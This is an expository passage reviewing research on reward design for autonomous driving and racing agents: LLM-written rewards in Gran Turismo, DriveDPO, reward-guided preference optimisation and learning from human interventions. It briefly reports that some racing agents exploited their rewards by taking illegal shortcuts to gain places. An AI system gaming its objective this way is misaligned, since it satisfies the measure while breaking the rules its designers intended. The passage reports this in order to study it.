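A language model can write a reward's terms as well as its weights. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked one to write rewards for an agent that would win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, the model wrote ten rewards, all weighted sums, and the system trained agents on five. A second model, which could process video, compared the agents in pairs, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers then commented on the best agent, and the first model used the comments to write new rewards.

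After four rounds, the researchers compared the final agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or driving off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The researchers ran each version of the system ten times.

| Version | Valid agents | Finished higher than Sophy on average |
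|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards a round, human comments | 10 | 3 |
| One reward a round, human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Ten rewards a round, comments from a model | 3 | 1 |

With human comments, the system could match or beat a reward that had taken experts far more work, but without them most of the final agents broke the limits. A reward not written by hand is evidently just as easy to exploit. Some agents had learned to gain places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers counted time off the course.

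The second model agreed with people on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which people agreed with one another. It used both video and numerical data about the cars' motion, and its agreement fell to 63% with video alone. The system ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and newer models would probably do better.

The system also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to decide which five of the ten rewards were worth training on. This probably helped little, because the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict results reliably, and each run collected at most 40. The ten rewards the model wrote also had much the same terms. When the researchers retuned the weights to match the best reward, almost all of the others became nearly identical to it. Choosing the weights was therefore still the hard part.

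### Imitation corrected by a score

Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce recorded human paths without inferring a reward. Its weakness is that distance from the human path is a poor measure of danger. If a driver stops 2 metres behind a queue, plans that stop 3 metres earlier and 3 metres later are equally far from the human path, but only the later one hits the last car.

Adding a reward can correct this. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) was an early example. Its planner first learned by imitation, then trained with rewards in a simulation built from real driving data.

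Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, combined the two signals differently. Their planner chooses among 8,192 paths taken from human driving. In the first stage, it learns to give each path a probability proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^0.1 × PDMS

The small exponent makes PDMS count for much more than similarity, and a path with a PDMS of zero gets zero probability.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developed for language models. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each drive's return with how much the planner has raised that path's probability since the start. Training therefore raises the probability of the better path relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. For each scene, the better path is the one with the highest combined score among 1,024 samples. The worse path is the one closest to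 the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the planner learns to reject paths that look human but are unsafe.

| Training | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 0.825 | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| PDMS only | 0.872 | 0.953 | 0.887 |
| Both | 0.888 | 0.979 | 0.936 |
| Both, then DPO | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.948 |

The planner trained only on PDMS made the most progress but scored worst on collisions and time to collision. Human paths seem to have provided some caution that the planner didn't learn from the score alone. The human motion anchor that Zhu and colleagues tested serves a similar purpose.

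PDMS and distance from one recorded driver determined every choice between these paths. Nobody compared them, despite the word "preference", so the gaps in what PDMS measures remain. In a closed-loop test, the planner had the highest success rate of the five compared, but it succeeded on only 31% of routes. Its comfort score was 27, while another planner scored 46.

TrajHF, another method from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to bring a planner closer to human driving style. It addresses people's preferences more directly, but Shang and colleagues point out that it doesn't explicitly account for safety.

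Imitation followed by reward training is still in use. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, first train a planner on human paths and rule scores, then fine-tune it with a reward that adds logarithms:

R = ω₁ · log(similarity) + ω₂ · log(NC) + ω₃ · log(DAC) + ω₄ · log((5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors, so NC and DAC still act as gates. The researchers take the quarter of the planner's paths closest to the human's and label each one separately, as desirable if R is above −0.6 and undesirable if below −1.0. This uses more of the data than one pair per scene, but the labels still come from a formula with hand-chosen weights and thresholds.

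### Learning from interventions

A person can also supervise a car and take over when it is about to make a mistake. These takeovers produce examples from the dangerous situations that ordinary recordings lack, and the engineer doesn't have to write a reward.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used human interventions to train a planner in a driving simulator. The screen showed where the car would go over the next second if it repeated its current action. If the predicted path led to a crash or off the road, the person took over with a gamepad. The planner learned to copy the person's action and to prefer it to its own.

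The method also applies that preference to the next four predicted positions, which cover 0.4 seconds. The planner therefore learns about places it would have reached if nobody had intervened. Looking further ahead gave worse results, because a swerve that is correct now may be wrong half a second later.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded human driving | 20,000 | 0% |
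| Best earlier intervention method | 4,900 | 46% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 2,900 | 76% |
| The human driver | – | 95% |

The two intervention methods trained for 10,000 steps in total, which took Cai and colleagues' method about 12 minutes. In a separate test with a trained program as the supervisor, the preferences were useful only alongside corrections that showed the planner what to do. The planner succeeded in 4% of scenes when it learned only from the preferences, 42% when it only copied the corrections, and 81% when it did both.

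The planner still failed in about a quarter of the new scenes. The method also assumes that the person always knows the right action, so it would learn a nervous supervisor's unnecessary braking as readily as a good correction. All the tests were in simulation, where a late intervention can't injure anyone. On a real road, one second of warning would give the supervisor very little time to react.
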